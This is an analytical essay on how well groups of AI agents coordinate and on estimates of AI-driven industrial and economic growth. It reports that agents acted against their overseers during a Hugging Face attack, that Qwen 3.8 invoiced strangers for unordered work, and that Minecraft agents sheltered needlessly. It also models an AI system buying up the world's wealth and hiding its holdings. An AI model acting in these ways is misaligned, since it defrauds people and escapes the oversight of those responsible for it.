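where *a*(*N*) is the expected highest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.5 for ten draws and about 2.5 for 100. On a task that involved sorting the members of a network into categories, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 should therefore score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single team of 100 gets only one draw and would need to average 92 just to keep up.

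Real scores don't exactly follow a normal distribution, but on 9 of the 12 tasks the formula correctly predicted whether ten teams would beat 100 single agents. The teams won on ten tasks, and averaged over all 12, their best score was 27% higher than the single agents'.

The other reason large teams disappoint is that their agents copy one another. Agents in the forum agreed with a named colleague more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. A small team benefits when a good idea spreads that fast, but a large one stops exploring. Hadfield and Koh warned about shared errors of this kind. Splitting the agents into separate teams reduces these errors because some agents then don't know what the others believe.

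Small teams of agents can be very efficient when they share evidence. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A team of three solved as many games as 13 agents working separately, and a team of five solved as many as 33. Separate agents waste much of their effort repeating each other's attempts, so this doesn't mean that five agents did the work of 33. The teams also started slowly because they first had to coordinate, and they pulled ahead only later.

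### Agents that learn to organise

People designed the teams in most of these trials. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that companies would soon train models to coordinate instead, and OpenAI has since done so. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with a common objective and tools for sending messages. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

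A larger group of agents needs much more reliable communication, even if its task is trivial. Suppose an agent must collect one fact from each of its *N* − 1 teammates, and each fact independently arrives and is correctly recorded with probability *q*. The agent gets all the facts with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). If *q* is 0.95, this is 86% for a team of four, 46% for a team of 16 and 0.6% for a team of 100.

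In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four very small models on a task of this kind. Each agent held one number, and the group had to list all the numbers in order. The researchers assigned no roles and gave the whole group a single reward. When they doubled the group to eight, it solved over 25 times as many problems as the best alternative method. In a second task, searching a maze, agents that communicated cut repeated work by nearly half. Agents rewarded only for their own success cooperated poorly. Both tasks were toy problems, but the experiment separates the effect of learned coordination from that of extra computing power, which the large commercial demonstrations do not.

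In the largest of those demonstrations, in September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică* estimates that the computing would have cost about $10 million at current prices, or $1,000 an agent.

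Each agent sent about three messages an hour on average and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message, so the agents spent nearly all their effort on the mathematics. People did little of the organising. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, notes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that OpenAI set up a few groups, redirected them once, and used its Codex software to pass the best ideas between them.

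Mollick used to think that people would have to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In October 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong, and that organising is one more skill models can learn. He argues that much of management exists to deal with human problems that agents largely lack, such as employees who guard their territory or seek promotion. An attack in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, supports his view. Hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated well with one another while acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. They formed teams and divided the work without being told to, and some sacrificed their own scores for the group.

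The Navier-Stokes proof is weaker evidence that AI agents organise well than the number of agents suggests. Brown told an interviewer that he wouldn't give the multi-agent approach even 10% of the credit, because the underlying model was so powerful. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are expensive. Mollick himself doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time.

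### Open-ended work

A test in the video game Minecraft came closer to that kind of work. In late October 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator's research lab and the start-up Olam Labs reported that 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had failed to build a thriving civilisation in the three hours they were given. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that almost all the agents sent their first message to Ada, the agent at the top of the directory, who became the leader without any election or discussion. Monsters killed 22 characters in the first 20 minutes. Death was a minor setback, because a character lost its equipment but returned at once, yet Ada told the others to wait in lit shelters until they received a short task.

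Food then ran short because so many agents were staying indoors out of caution, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, and the colony appointed fishers, cooks, couriers and stock-keepers to ration it. Four agents spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertiliser operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. The colony sent about 5,900 messages in all, or nearly 40 per agent per hour, about 13 times the rate in the Navier-Stokes project. The agents could plainly coordinate, but they were poor at judging whether a task was worth doing. This was a single run with one model, so another attempt might go differently.

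The 100 agents in a simulated town mostly failed to respond when economic conditions changed. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) modelled a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where agents worked shifts, ran businesses and could set prices and wages. Most of the 91 runs used Qwen3.8-27B and the rest used gpt-oss-20b. When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, the town's businesses earned 4.6 times as much, but wages hardly changed and owners repriced only 0.3% of the items on their menus. Agents who received a cash grant still held 96.7% of it almost two weeks later. Between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed.

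In Hayek's account, prices transmit information about distant events, but they can do this only if somebody changes them. Only about 18 of some 28,000 tool calls in a run were to the price-setting tool. Regmi and colleagues point out that the starting menus were part of the reason. The agents also had no common goal, so the town is not a test of a well-run AI company. It does show that a market needs more than agents that are able to trade. Replacing the model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, which is a reason not to expect the same results from stronger models.

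Single agents have done no better with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models were each given $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. After reaching the limits on its email accounts, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent was idle for most of its time, and one running Meta's Muse model was idle for more than 40 hours without a break.

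Three days is a short time to start a business, and many people would also have earned nothing. The experiment also didn't test teamwork. But an organisation made of copies of these models would have the same judgement, so dividing the work among 1,000 of them wouldn't fix a bad plan.

### Which tasks suit groups of agents

The groups that did well had work they could divide or approach in many ways at once. Most of them also had an easy way to tell good results from bad. A group with a proof checker or a game score can discard the mistakes of nearly all its members and keep the one success. The Minecraft colony had no score to show that hiding indoors was doing it more harm than the monsters had. Kim and colleagues' results on financial analysis suggest that a coordinator can do some of this checking when there is no automatic test, although less reliably.

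The colony and the town existed entirely inside computers, so being digital is not enough for agents to organise well. None of these experiments tested how agents would run a building site, and there is reason to expect the best methods to work less well there. When ten teams work in parallel and only one result is used, little is wasted if the results are computer programs. A company could compare ten factory designs in simulation, but it couldn't afford to build all ten and keep the best.

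Even on suitable tasks, adding agents mainly makes the work faster. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, performance improved most between one agent and ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that *n* agents running GPT-5.6 Sol make progress faster than one agent by a factor of *n* raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7.

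| Agents | Speed-up if the power is 0.5 | Speed-up if the power is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

If this held at every size, 10,000 agents would use between 16 and 100 times as much computing power for each unit of progress as one agent working alone. Ord's range matches economists' estimates for human teams, so by this measure agents lose about as much efficiency as people do by getting in one another's way. Their advantage is that copying an agent is much faster than hiring a person.

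Naam concludes from such figures in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. However, a team in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment solved a game that no single agent had solved in any trial, which counts against a strict version of this view. Naam accepts that the data are limited and that better training could change the conclusion.

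His argument is about how much present models gain from large numbers, and it doesn't limit what a more capable model could do. Some of the difficulties above would remain for a superintelligence. Agents that need the same file, machine or test site have to take turns however clever they are, and adding workers can't speed up a plan whose steps depend on one another. But a superintelligence would by definition have much better judgement than the agents that hid from zombies or invoiced strangers. It could recognise a failing plan without waiting for a score, so the methods that now work for proofs and programs would work for far more of what an organisation does.

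## What better direction could get from existing workers and machines

Premise 2 depends on how much more today's workers and machines could produce under better direction, before anyone builds a new robot. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate that they could produce about ten times today's physical output. They call their work a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

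Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones. An AI system would watch the work, advise each person in real time and redesign the process for the whole factory. On a large project, it would track everyone at once and change the plan when things went wrong. None of this needs advances in robotics, so they expect it to come before fully automated factories. They calculate the total gain by multiplying three separate gains.

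| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | about 2 |
| Organisations are better run | about 3 |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 |
| All together | 12, which they round to about 10 |

### How much workers and factories differ

The first factor is based on differences in output between people doing the same job. Davidson and Hadshar cite two studies, mostly of manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. On a normal distribution, only about one worker in 700 is that good. For a factor of two, AI advice would therefore have to make nearly everyone as productive as the best person in a large factory, or slightly better. People can learn a good worker's methods from advice, but they can't gain strength, stamina or steady hands that way.

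The gain could also be more than twofold. A reader commenting on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* relayed the objection that differences between workers have a fat tail, meaning that a few people outperform the rest by far more than a normal distribution would predict. One study that Davidson and Hadshar cite in a footnote fits this description. It valued performance in dollars and estimated that workers one, two and three standard deviations above average perform at 2, 7 and 25 times the median. Such gaps are more plausible for salespeople or inventors than for bricklayers, because there is a physical limit to how many bricks one person can lay in a day.

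There is much more evidence on the second factor. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on why some businesses get more from their inputs than others. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th with the same measured inputs. Differences in the product can't explain all of this gap, because plants that make nearly the same product, such as cement, block ice, white bread or oak flooring, also differ by about a factor of two.

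Davidson and Hadshar get their factor of three by asking what would happen if an average firm improved by two standard deviations. Syverson's figure gives a smaller answer. The natural logarithm of 1.92 is about 0.65, and on a normal distribution the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.25, and an improvement of two multiplies output by

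e^(2 × 0.254) ≈ 1.7

This is the bottom of the 1.7 to 3.7 range that Davidson and Hadshar took from three papers. Output per worker varies more, by a factor of about four between the same percentiles, and the same calculation then gives almost exactly three. But a plant can have high output per worker because it owns more machines, which better direction doesn't supply. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by using two standard deviations rather than three, because AI without advanced robotics would be slow to improve a firm's equipment.

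Even the factor of 1.7 includes differences that have causes other than management. Two machines that cost the same may not be equally good. A well-run plant in a small town may also look unproductive because it has too few customers to keep it busy. Syverson (2004) gives the example of manufactured ice, which is much the same everywhere but expensive to transport. An efficient ice plant therefore can't take customers from a wasteful one far away, and both survive.

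In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) tried to separate out the part due to management by surveying 32,000 American manufacturing plants about their use of structured practices. Differences in these practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. A fifth of Syverson's gap, measured in logarithms, would make a plant near the top only about 14% more productive than one near the bottom.

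The 14% figure is probably too low for all that better direction could achieve, because a survey of standard practices would not capture a brilliant decision about what to make. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Companies evidently struggle to copy their own best methods from one site to another, and AI managers should be unusually good at such copying.

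### A trial in Indian textile mills

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether good management makes plants more productive by running an experiment on large textile firms near Mumbai. Surveys can't show this, because productive plants may just be better able to afford good managers. Consultants from Accenture spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial. They then spent another four months at randomly chosen plants, helping to introduce the practices they had recommended, including regular machine maintenance, quality checks and stock control. The changes typically required no new equipment, so the trial comes close to measuring the effect of better direction alone.

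Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, defects fell by about a third and stocks of materials by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000, and the help cost $75,000 per plant at a reduced research rate. Within three years, the firms that received the help had opened more plants.

The result is far below a factor of three, but it came from five months of consulting, which is much less than superintelligent management. According to an early draft by Bloom and colleagues (2010), the firms did not change their staffing levels, investment plans or range of products during the trial, and changing any of those might have added more. But the mills also had a lot of room to improve. On a scale of management practices from 1 to 5, the firms in the trial averaged 2.60, against 3.33 for American manufacturers.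 A plant that already checks its quality every day would gain less from advice to do so.

Many owners had missed these gains because they had never heard of the practices. Others meant to introduce them but never found the time, and some families couldn't agree. The worst firms survived competition because the best ones couldn't expand. Owners wanted a trusted relative in charge of each factory, because they feared that a manager from outside the family would cheat them, for instance by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices and taking a share. The number of male relatives was the best predictor of a firm's size. The best-managed firm had only one plant, because its founder had no brothers or sons.

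This is a severe principal-agent problem, and an AI manager could do more about it than give advice. An owner who trusted one AI manager could put a copy in every factory, without needing another brother to run each new one. If owners were right to trust the AI, good firms could then take over the work of bad ones, a gain the consultants' 17% doesn't include.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half the practices but were still clearly better managed than the others. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had reached other firms in the study. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time. An AI manager needn't resign or run short of time, so it might keep up most of the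 practices that the plants dropped.

### Whether the three gains multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent and that machines never run short, and both assumptions are doubtful. A well-run firm is productive partly because it hires and trains its workers well, so some of the gain from better workers is already counted in the gain from better firms. And a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists doesn't double its output when it hires ten more machinists for the same shift.

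A standard way to account for scarce machines is to assume that output grows in proportion to labour raised to a power of about 0.6. Doubling either the number of workers or what each worker can do then multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The total depends on the figure used for better-run firms.

| Gain from better-run firms | Where the figure comes from | Total gain in output |
|---|---|---|
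| 1.17 | The Indian trial | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | Two standard deviations of Syverson's spread | 3.8 |
| 3 | Davidson and Hadshar | 6.9 |

These totals use both of Davidson and Hadshar's factors for workers and don't adjust for the overlap between good workers and good firms, so they may be too high. Night shifts, on the other hand, would raise them. If all the extra workers used machines that now stand idle at night, doubling the number of workers could double output, and the middle row would rise from 3.8 to about 5. Running machines for longer would also help an automated economy. In Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, running all equipment around the clock cuts the time needed to double electricity output from 4.3 years to 2.4, before construction delays. But longer hours can't add output from power stations or blast furnaces that already run day and night.

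A gain of about fourfold therefore seems easier to defend than tenfold. All these figures come from comparing existing workers and firms, so they can't include methods that nobody uses yet. Davidson said in the forum discussion that the estimate assumes AI only as capable as top humans. A superintelligence might find a much better way to run a steelworks, but we can't tell how much better from the gaps between today's steelworks.

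### Whether people would go along with it

Davidson and Hadshar accept that directing workers this closely might reduce workers' freedom, and that adaptability and regulation would affect how fast the practice spread. A worker who dislikes being filmed all day can quit, join a union or leave the phone in a locker. Employers could pay workers to consent. If monitoring doubled what a worker produced, a firm could raise wages by half and still gain. Higher pay doesn't remove tiredness, though, and working for a year at a pace the best worker can keep up for an hour may injure an average worker.

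Owners may be slower to agree than workers. Accenture offered free consulting to 66 Indian firms, on condition that senior managers spent one day a week on it, and 49 didn't take part. Even well-informed companies can be slow to change. The American car industry took two decades to adopt Japanese lean manufacturing, although its competitors were already using it. AI firms could avoid much of this delay by buying factories and running them directly, but the staff would still have to learn the new methods.

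AI systems have begun to run small physical businesses. *Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes one attempt, which made a loss. This is weak evidence of how well an AI system can direct staff, since high rent or a quiet street can make a café lose money under any manager. Repeating the Indian trial with AI in place of the consultants would be a much better test.

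### Buying what already exists

Instead of advising owners, a system could become one. Suppose it starts with $10 billion and wants to match the personal wealth of everyone else. The bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025, in 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's wealth. Taking $500 trillion as a round figure, the number of doublings needed is

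log₂(500 trillion / 10 billion) = log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6

A fortune that doubles every year reaches the target in about 16 years. At 20% annual growth, it doubles every 3.8 years and takes about 59 years. Other people's wealth also grows. It rose by 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025, although a falling dollar inflated the second figure. The last column of the table assumes that other people's wealth grows by 5% a year.

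| Return per year | Years if other wealth stays at $500 trillion | Years if other wealth grows by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59 | 81 |
| 50% | 27 | 30 |
| 100% | 16 | 17 |

Sixteen years is short by historical standards, but the calculation assumes that the return stays the same at every size. The fortune would pass $100 billion after 3.3 doublings, with more than 12 still to go, and UBS counts only 19 people above that level. Present agents earned almost nothing when they tried to run real businesses, and they are not close to either rate even with $300.

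Buying a factory at full value makes the buyer richer only if the factory becomes worth more under the new management. Suppose a factory earns $1 million a year and sells for ten times its earnings, or $10 million. If an AI system raises its earnings to $1.5 million, the factory is worth $15 million at the same multiple, a gain of 50%. The system can't repeat that gain at the same factory, so it has to find another badly run one. After ten doublings, it would need to find about $10 trillion worth of such factories.

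Once owners noticed that a few factories had become 50% more valuable, the next seller could ask for $15 million, and at that price the buyer would gain nothing. A trader who spots a cheap share has the same problem, because a small order gets the low price but a large one pushes the price up. If rival buyers also have good AI systems, they will bid for the same bargains. However, Binder expects idle and underused factories to produce more when an investment boom raises prices and makes their goods more profitable.

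The system also couldn't easily work out the lowest price each owner would accept. A reader commenting on Davidson and MacAskill's podcast distinguishes facts an AI system can learn by studying the world, such as the resources that go into a chair, from facts it would have to learn about particular people, such as the pay at which someone would agree to dig trenches. People have good reason to hide their lowest price when they negotiate. Some owners won't sell a family firm or a home at any price the buyer would want to pay.

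Much of what money can buy would also be of little use for making things. In Binder's model the American economy begins with about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, most of it in housing, offices, shops, healthcare and other areas that are larger than fast industrial growth requires. Binder included the option of dismantling such assets and reusing their parts, while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Even with an unrealistically high share of the value recovered, this brought forward the growth of electricity output by a few months at most, because people were already using most of the assets and buildings such as houses are poorly suited to industrial production.

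Ownership also depends on the law. An AI system would normally hold property through a company or a person, and it would need courts to enforce its contracts with tenants, suppliers and staff. In a policy brief also called *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom (2011) explains that Indian courts were too overwhelmed to prosecute fraud reliably, so the mill owners didn't dare let outsiders run their factories. Their legal claim to a factory was worth less because they couldn't rely on the courts to enforce it against a manager.

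Courts can also refuse to enforce a claim. A government could tax a very large holder, block its purchases or freeze its accounts, and it would have years to do so at any of the rates in the table. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, thinks that wealth is less likely to become a government target when more people share it. By that reasoning, a single owner heading for half the world's wealth would be a more likely target. The system might hide its holdings behind thousands of companies, but those companies would still depend on banks and property registers that people control.

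### A higher level of output

If better direction quadrupled output over ten years, output would grow by about 15% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. That rise could happen only once, and any further improvement in management would have to come from a new discovery.

The extra output could, however, be invested in new production. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Suppose an economy makes 100 units a year, consumes 80 and invests 20. If its output rises to 400 and consumption doubles to 160, it has 240 units left to invest, 12 times as much as before. It could then build factories, power stations and machine tools much faster than any economy does today. But each new factory would need staff, and the office workers would already have moved to manual jobs by then, so more factories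 would soon add little unless machines could also do the staff's work.

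## How fast a fully automated economy could double

If machines could do the work of factory staff, an economy could make more workers as well as more equipment. Today it can make only the equipment, and each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers is fixed. Suppose output is proportional to labour to the power 0.6 times machinery to the power 0.4. With a fixed workforce, doubling the machinery multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Sixteen times as much machinery only triples output, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises sixteenfold. Eventually replacements use up everything people are willing to save, and growth stops until someone finds a better way to make things.

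Robots and computer chips would remove this limit because factories can make them too. Doubling the machinery and the robot workforce together doubles output, and the extra output can be used for the next doubling, even if nobody invents anything. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman points out that countries already grow by duplication. He gives the example of Japan, which has many times Singapore's population and a much larger economy, largely because it does more of the same things.

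How fast a fully automated economy could double depends on how long its equipment takes to produce a second set. Researchers have estimated this from the price of a single robot, from the accounts of American manufacturing, and from the whole network of industries that supply one another.

### How soon a robot would pay for itself

The payback time of a machine is the time it takes to produce value equal to its own cost. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that AI controls as skilfully as the best workers control their own bodies. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot does six times as much, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and works better than the average person (a factor of two). That makes $240,000 of work a year. If the robot costs $100,000, its payback time is

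100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Binder calculates that a robot would earn back its price in six weeks. He values its work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about $260,000, and assumes a price of $30,000. Davidson and Hadshar value the work at nearly the same amount, so almost all the difference between the two estimates comes from the price. They used a price within the 2025 range for humanoid robots, while Binder assumes that factories make the robots in the same numbers as cars. He is more cautious in his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he calls a mass-production cost below $100,000 plausible.

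Even if a robot pays for itself in five months, the number of robots may take longer to double. A robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, somebody has to build and pay for a whole second factory within that year. Davidson and Hadshar account for this by multiplying the factory's share of the price by the number of years over which its cost is spread, then dividing by the doubling time in years.

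Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for factories and tools, spread over ten years. With a doubling time of *T* years, that share becomes $200,000/*T*. The robots' work covers the cost of doubling their number when

240,000 *T* = 80,000 + 200,000/*T*

The solution is *T* ≈ 1.1 years, so a five-month payback time gives a doubling time of 13 months. With the same proportions, Binder's six weeks become about six months. The $20,000 share is illustrative and may be too low, because the firms that supply motors, batteries and steel also need new factories. At $40,000, the doubling time would be 17 months.

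Building quickly also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling the robot population every five months would mean finishing factories in weeks. Prices also don't show that robots supply only labour, which can't replace steel or electricity. If steel output doubles only every two years, robots that pay for themselves in six weeks will soon run out of steel to work with. A short payback time is therefore good evidence that investors would want to build robots, but much weaker evidence of how fast they could build them.

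After allowing for new factories and the extra cost of rushing, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then reduce it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price of a robot. They trust this method less than their other one, which starts from factories.

### What factories produce compared with what they cost

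The other method compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value the factory adds each year, meaning its sales minus the materials and services it buys. A factory with $1 billion of equipment that adds $500 million a year would take two years to produce the value of its equipment.

*The Industrial Explosion* misprints this calculation in two ways. It gives the formula upside down, with value added divided by capital, and it states that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both amounts should be in trillions. The official figure for value added was $2,684.5 billion, according to *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added*, in the Economic Report of the President (2025). For capital, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives $33.7 trillion for all private fixed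 assets except housing in 2022. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be 16% of that, which is reasonable for a sector that produced 12% of private value added. The corrected calculation is

5.4 trillion / 2.7 trillion per year = 2 years

This is still a payback time, which ignores the output of the machines added during those two years. If every new machine started work at once, the capital stock would grow at 2.7/5.4, or 50% a year, and would double in 0.693/0.5 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months. But some of the output must replace worn-out equipment. If 8% of the stock wore out each year, growth would fall to 42% and the doubling time would rise to about 20 months.

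Davidson and Hadshar reach a doubling time of a year or less by assuming that superhuman direction would speed up production by a factor of two to four. The estimates above for better-run firms ranged from a factor of 1.17, in the Indian trial, to 1.7, from the spread between plants. Those gains would shorten a 20-month doubling time to between 11 and 16 months.

*The Industrial Explosion* is also inconsistent. Its main text puts the first doubling times "on the order of a year", but the appendix with the calculations concludes "a few years". The appendix applies the longer figure to the real world, yet the factors it has just listed, such as human help and existing factories, would make real growth faster than in its hypothetical case. It also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw on the rest of the economy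 for parts and power, so they are weak evidence that the whole economy could double at that pace.

The manufacturing ratio has a similar gap. Value added leaves out the electricity, ore and transport that factories buy, which come from power stations, mines and railways with their own equipment. An economy that doubled only its factories would run short of these inputs, so a proper estimate has to include the equipment of every supplier, and of every supplier's suppliers.

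### The von Neumann method

Input-output analysis records what each industry needs from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy described this way could grow if it reinvested everything.

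Binder's model treats the economy as closed, so every input to production is itself a product. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the problem as finding the largest ratio of output to the amount used in production that every product can reach. If that ratio is below one, the economy shrinks. Binder uses a version in which growth is continuous and equipment lasts for years.

Take an economy with only two industries, one making machines and the other making materials. The table shows what each industry needs to produce $1 of output a year.

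| Industry | Machines used up | Materials used up | Machinery installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.05 | $0.30 | $0.80 |
| Materials | $0.05 | $0.20 | $1.50 |

Economists write these numbers as two matrices, with a row for each product and a column for each industry:

*A* = [[0.05, 0.05], [0.30, 0.20]] and *K* = [[0.8, 1.5], [0, 0]]

*A* holds the inputs that production uses up, and *K* holds the equipment that has to be in place. The second row of *K* is zero because nobody in this economy keeps materials as equipment. If *x* lists the output of each industry and *I* is the identity matrix, the maximum growth rate *g* satisfies

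(*I* − *A*)*x* = *gKx*

The left side is what remains of each product after production has used up its inputs. The right side is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate *g*.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. The materials industry must supply both industries and have nothing left over, so if its output is *m*,

*m* = 0.30 × 100 + 0.20*m*, which gives *m* = 37.5

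Production uses up 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 37.5 ≈ $6.9 of machines, which leaves $93.1 as new equipment. The equipment already installed is worth 0.8 × 100 + 1.5 × 37.5 ≈ $136.3. Therefore

*g* = 93.1 / 136.3 ≈ 0.68 per year

and the doubling time is 0.693/0.68, or about 1.01 years.

If materials plants need twice as much machinery, $3.00 instead of $1.50 for each dollar of output, the installed equipment rises to $192.5, growth falls to 0.48 a year and the doubling time becomes 1.43 years. The doubling time lengthens by 41% because materials plants originally held 41% of the machinery. Equipment that makes up a small part of the total hardly affects the doubling time, even if it is expensive. With the original machinery requirements, if 10% of all machinery wears out each year, *g* falls by exactly 0.10, to 0.58, and doubling takes 1.19 years.

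### Binder's estimate for the American economy

Binder applied this method to the American government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 of them and adds two, robots and computing. In the model, a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. A server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers doing mental work. Binder also added roads, water systems and other public works that private industry depends on, which raised the value of equipment in the model from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

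According to his article, the economy could double about once a year, in well under two years with construction delays, and every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in years to show how much each assumption matters. Each row also includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Present working hours | Round-the-clock shifts with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
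|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume roughly 40% to 50% of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could maintain machines and change tools faster than people do. The bottom row is comparable to the growth of a real country, where people consume part of what they make. Its doubling times range from just over one year to three. The article's figure of 20 months is about twice the doubling time with no delays, so it seems to leave out construction delays.

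Delays reduce growth because a half-built factory uses steel and machinery but produces nothing. In a simple case, suppose an economy could grow at rate *a* if new equipment started work immediately, but it actually starts after *τ* years. The growth rate then satisfies

*g* = *a* e^(−*gτ*)

With *a* = 0.79, a six-month delay reduces growth to 0.59, and a one-year delay reduces it to 0.49. Delays slow a faster economy more, so with a one-year delay, doubling *a* to 1.58 raises growth by only about half, from 0.49 to 0.75.

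A factory that takes a year to build has an average delay of about six months, because materials keep arriving until just before it opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy in Binder's model doubles in 1.5 years with round-the-clock shifts, before subtracting any consumption. His claim that ordinary construction times don't prevent fast growth holds up well within the model.

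In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the effort would go into the buildings, machine tools and metals that the robots worked with, so the price of a robot is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could grow.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using only 45 industries for each, and found comparable rates, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry. That version gave 0.54 a year for the United States, a little lower than the 0.61 from the detailed tables. He found no reliable data for China, which makes far more of the world's machinery and would be the most useful comparison.

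### Getting there from today's economy

An annual doubling time applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so Binder separately calculated how long it would take to reach the faster path.

He begins with a simple case in which investors build an automated sector alongside the existing economy. The new sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The old economy also sends it a fraction *i* of its output every year. If κ is the number of years of output that the equipment is worth, total output doubles after

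*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *g*κ/*i*)

With *g* = 0.6, κ = 3 and 13% of output invested, this takes about 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. These are close to the five and twelve years that *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports. Making the investment 130 times smaller adds only eight years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly on its own output. A government that tried to prevent rapid growth by keeping the initial investment small would therefore delay it by only a few years.

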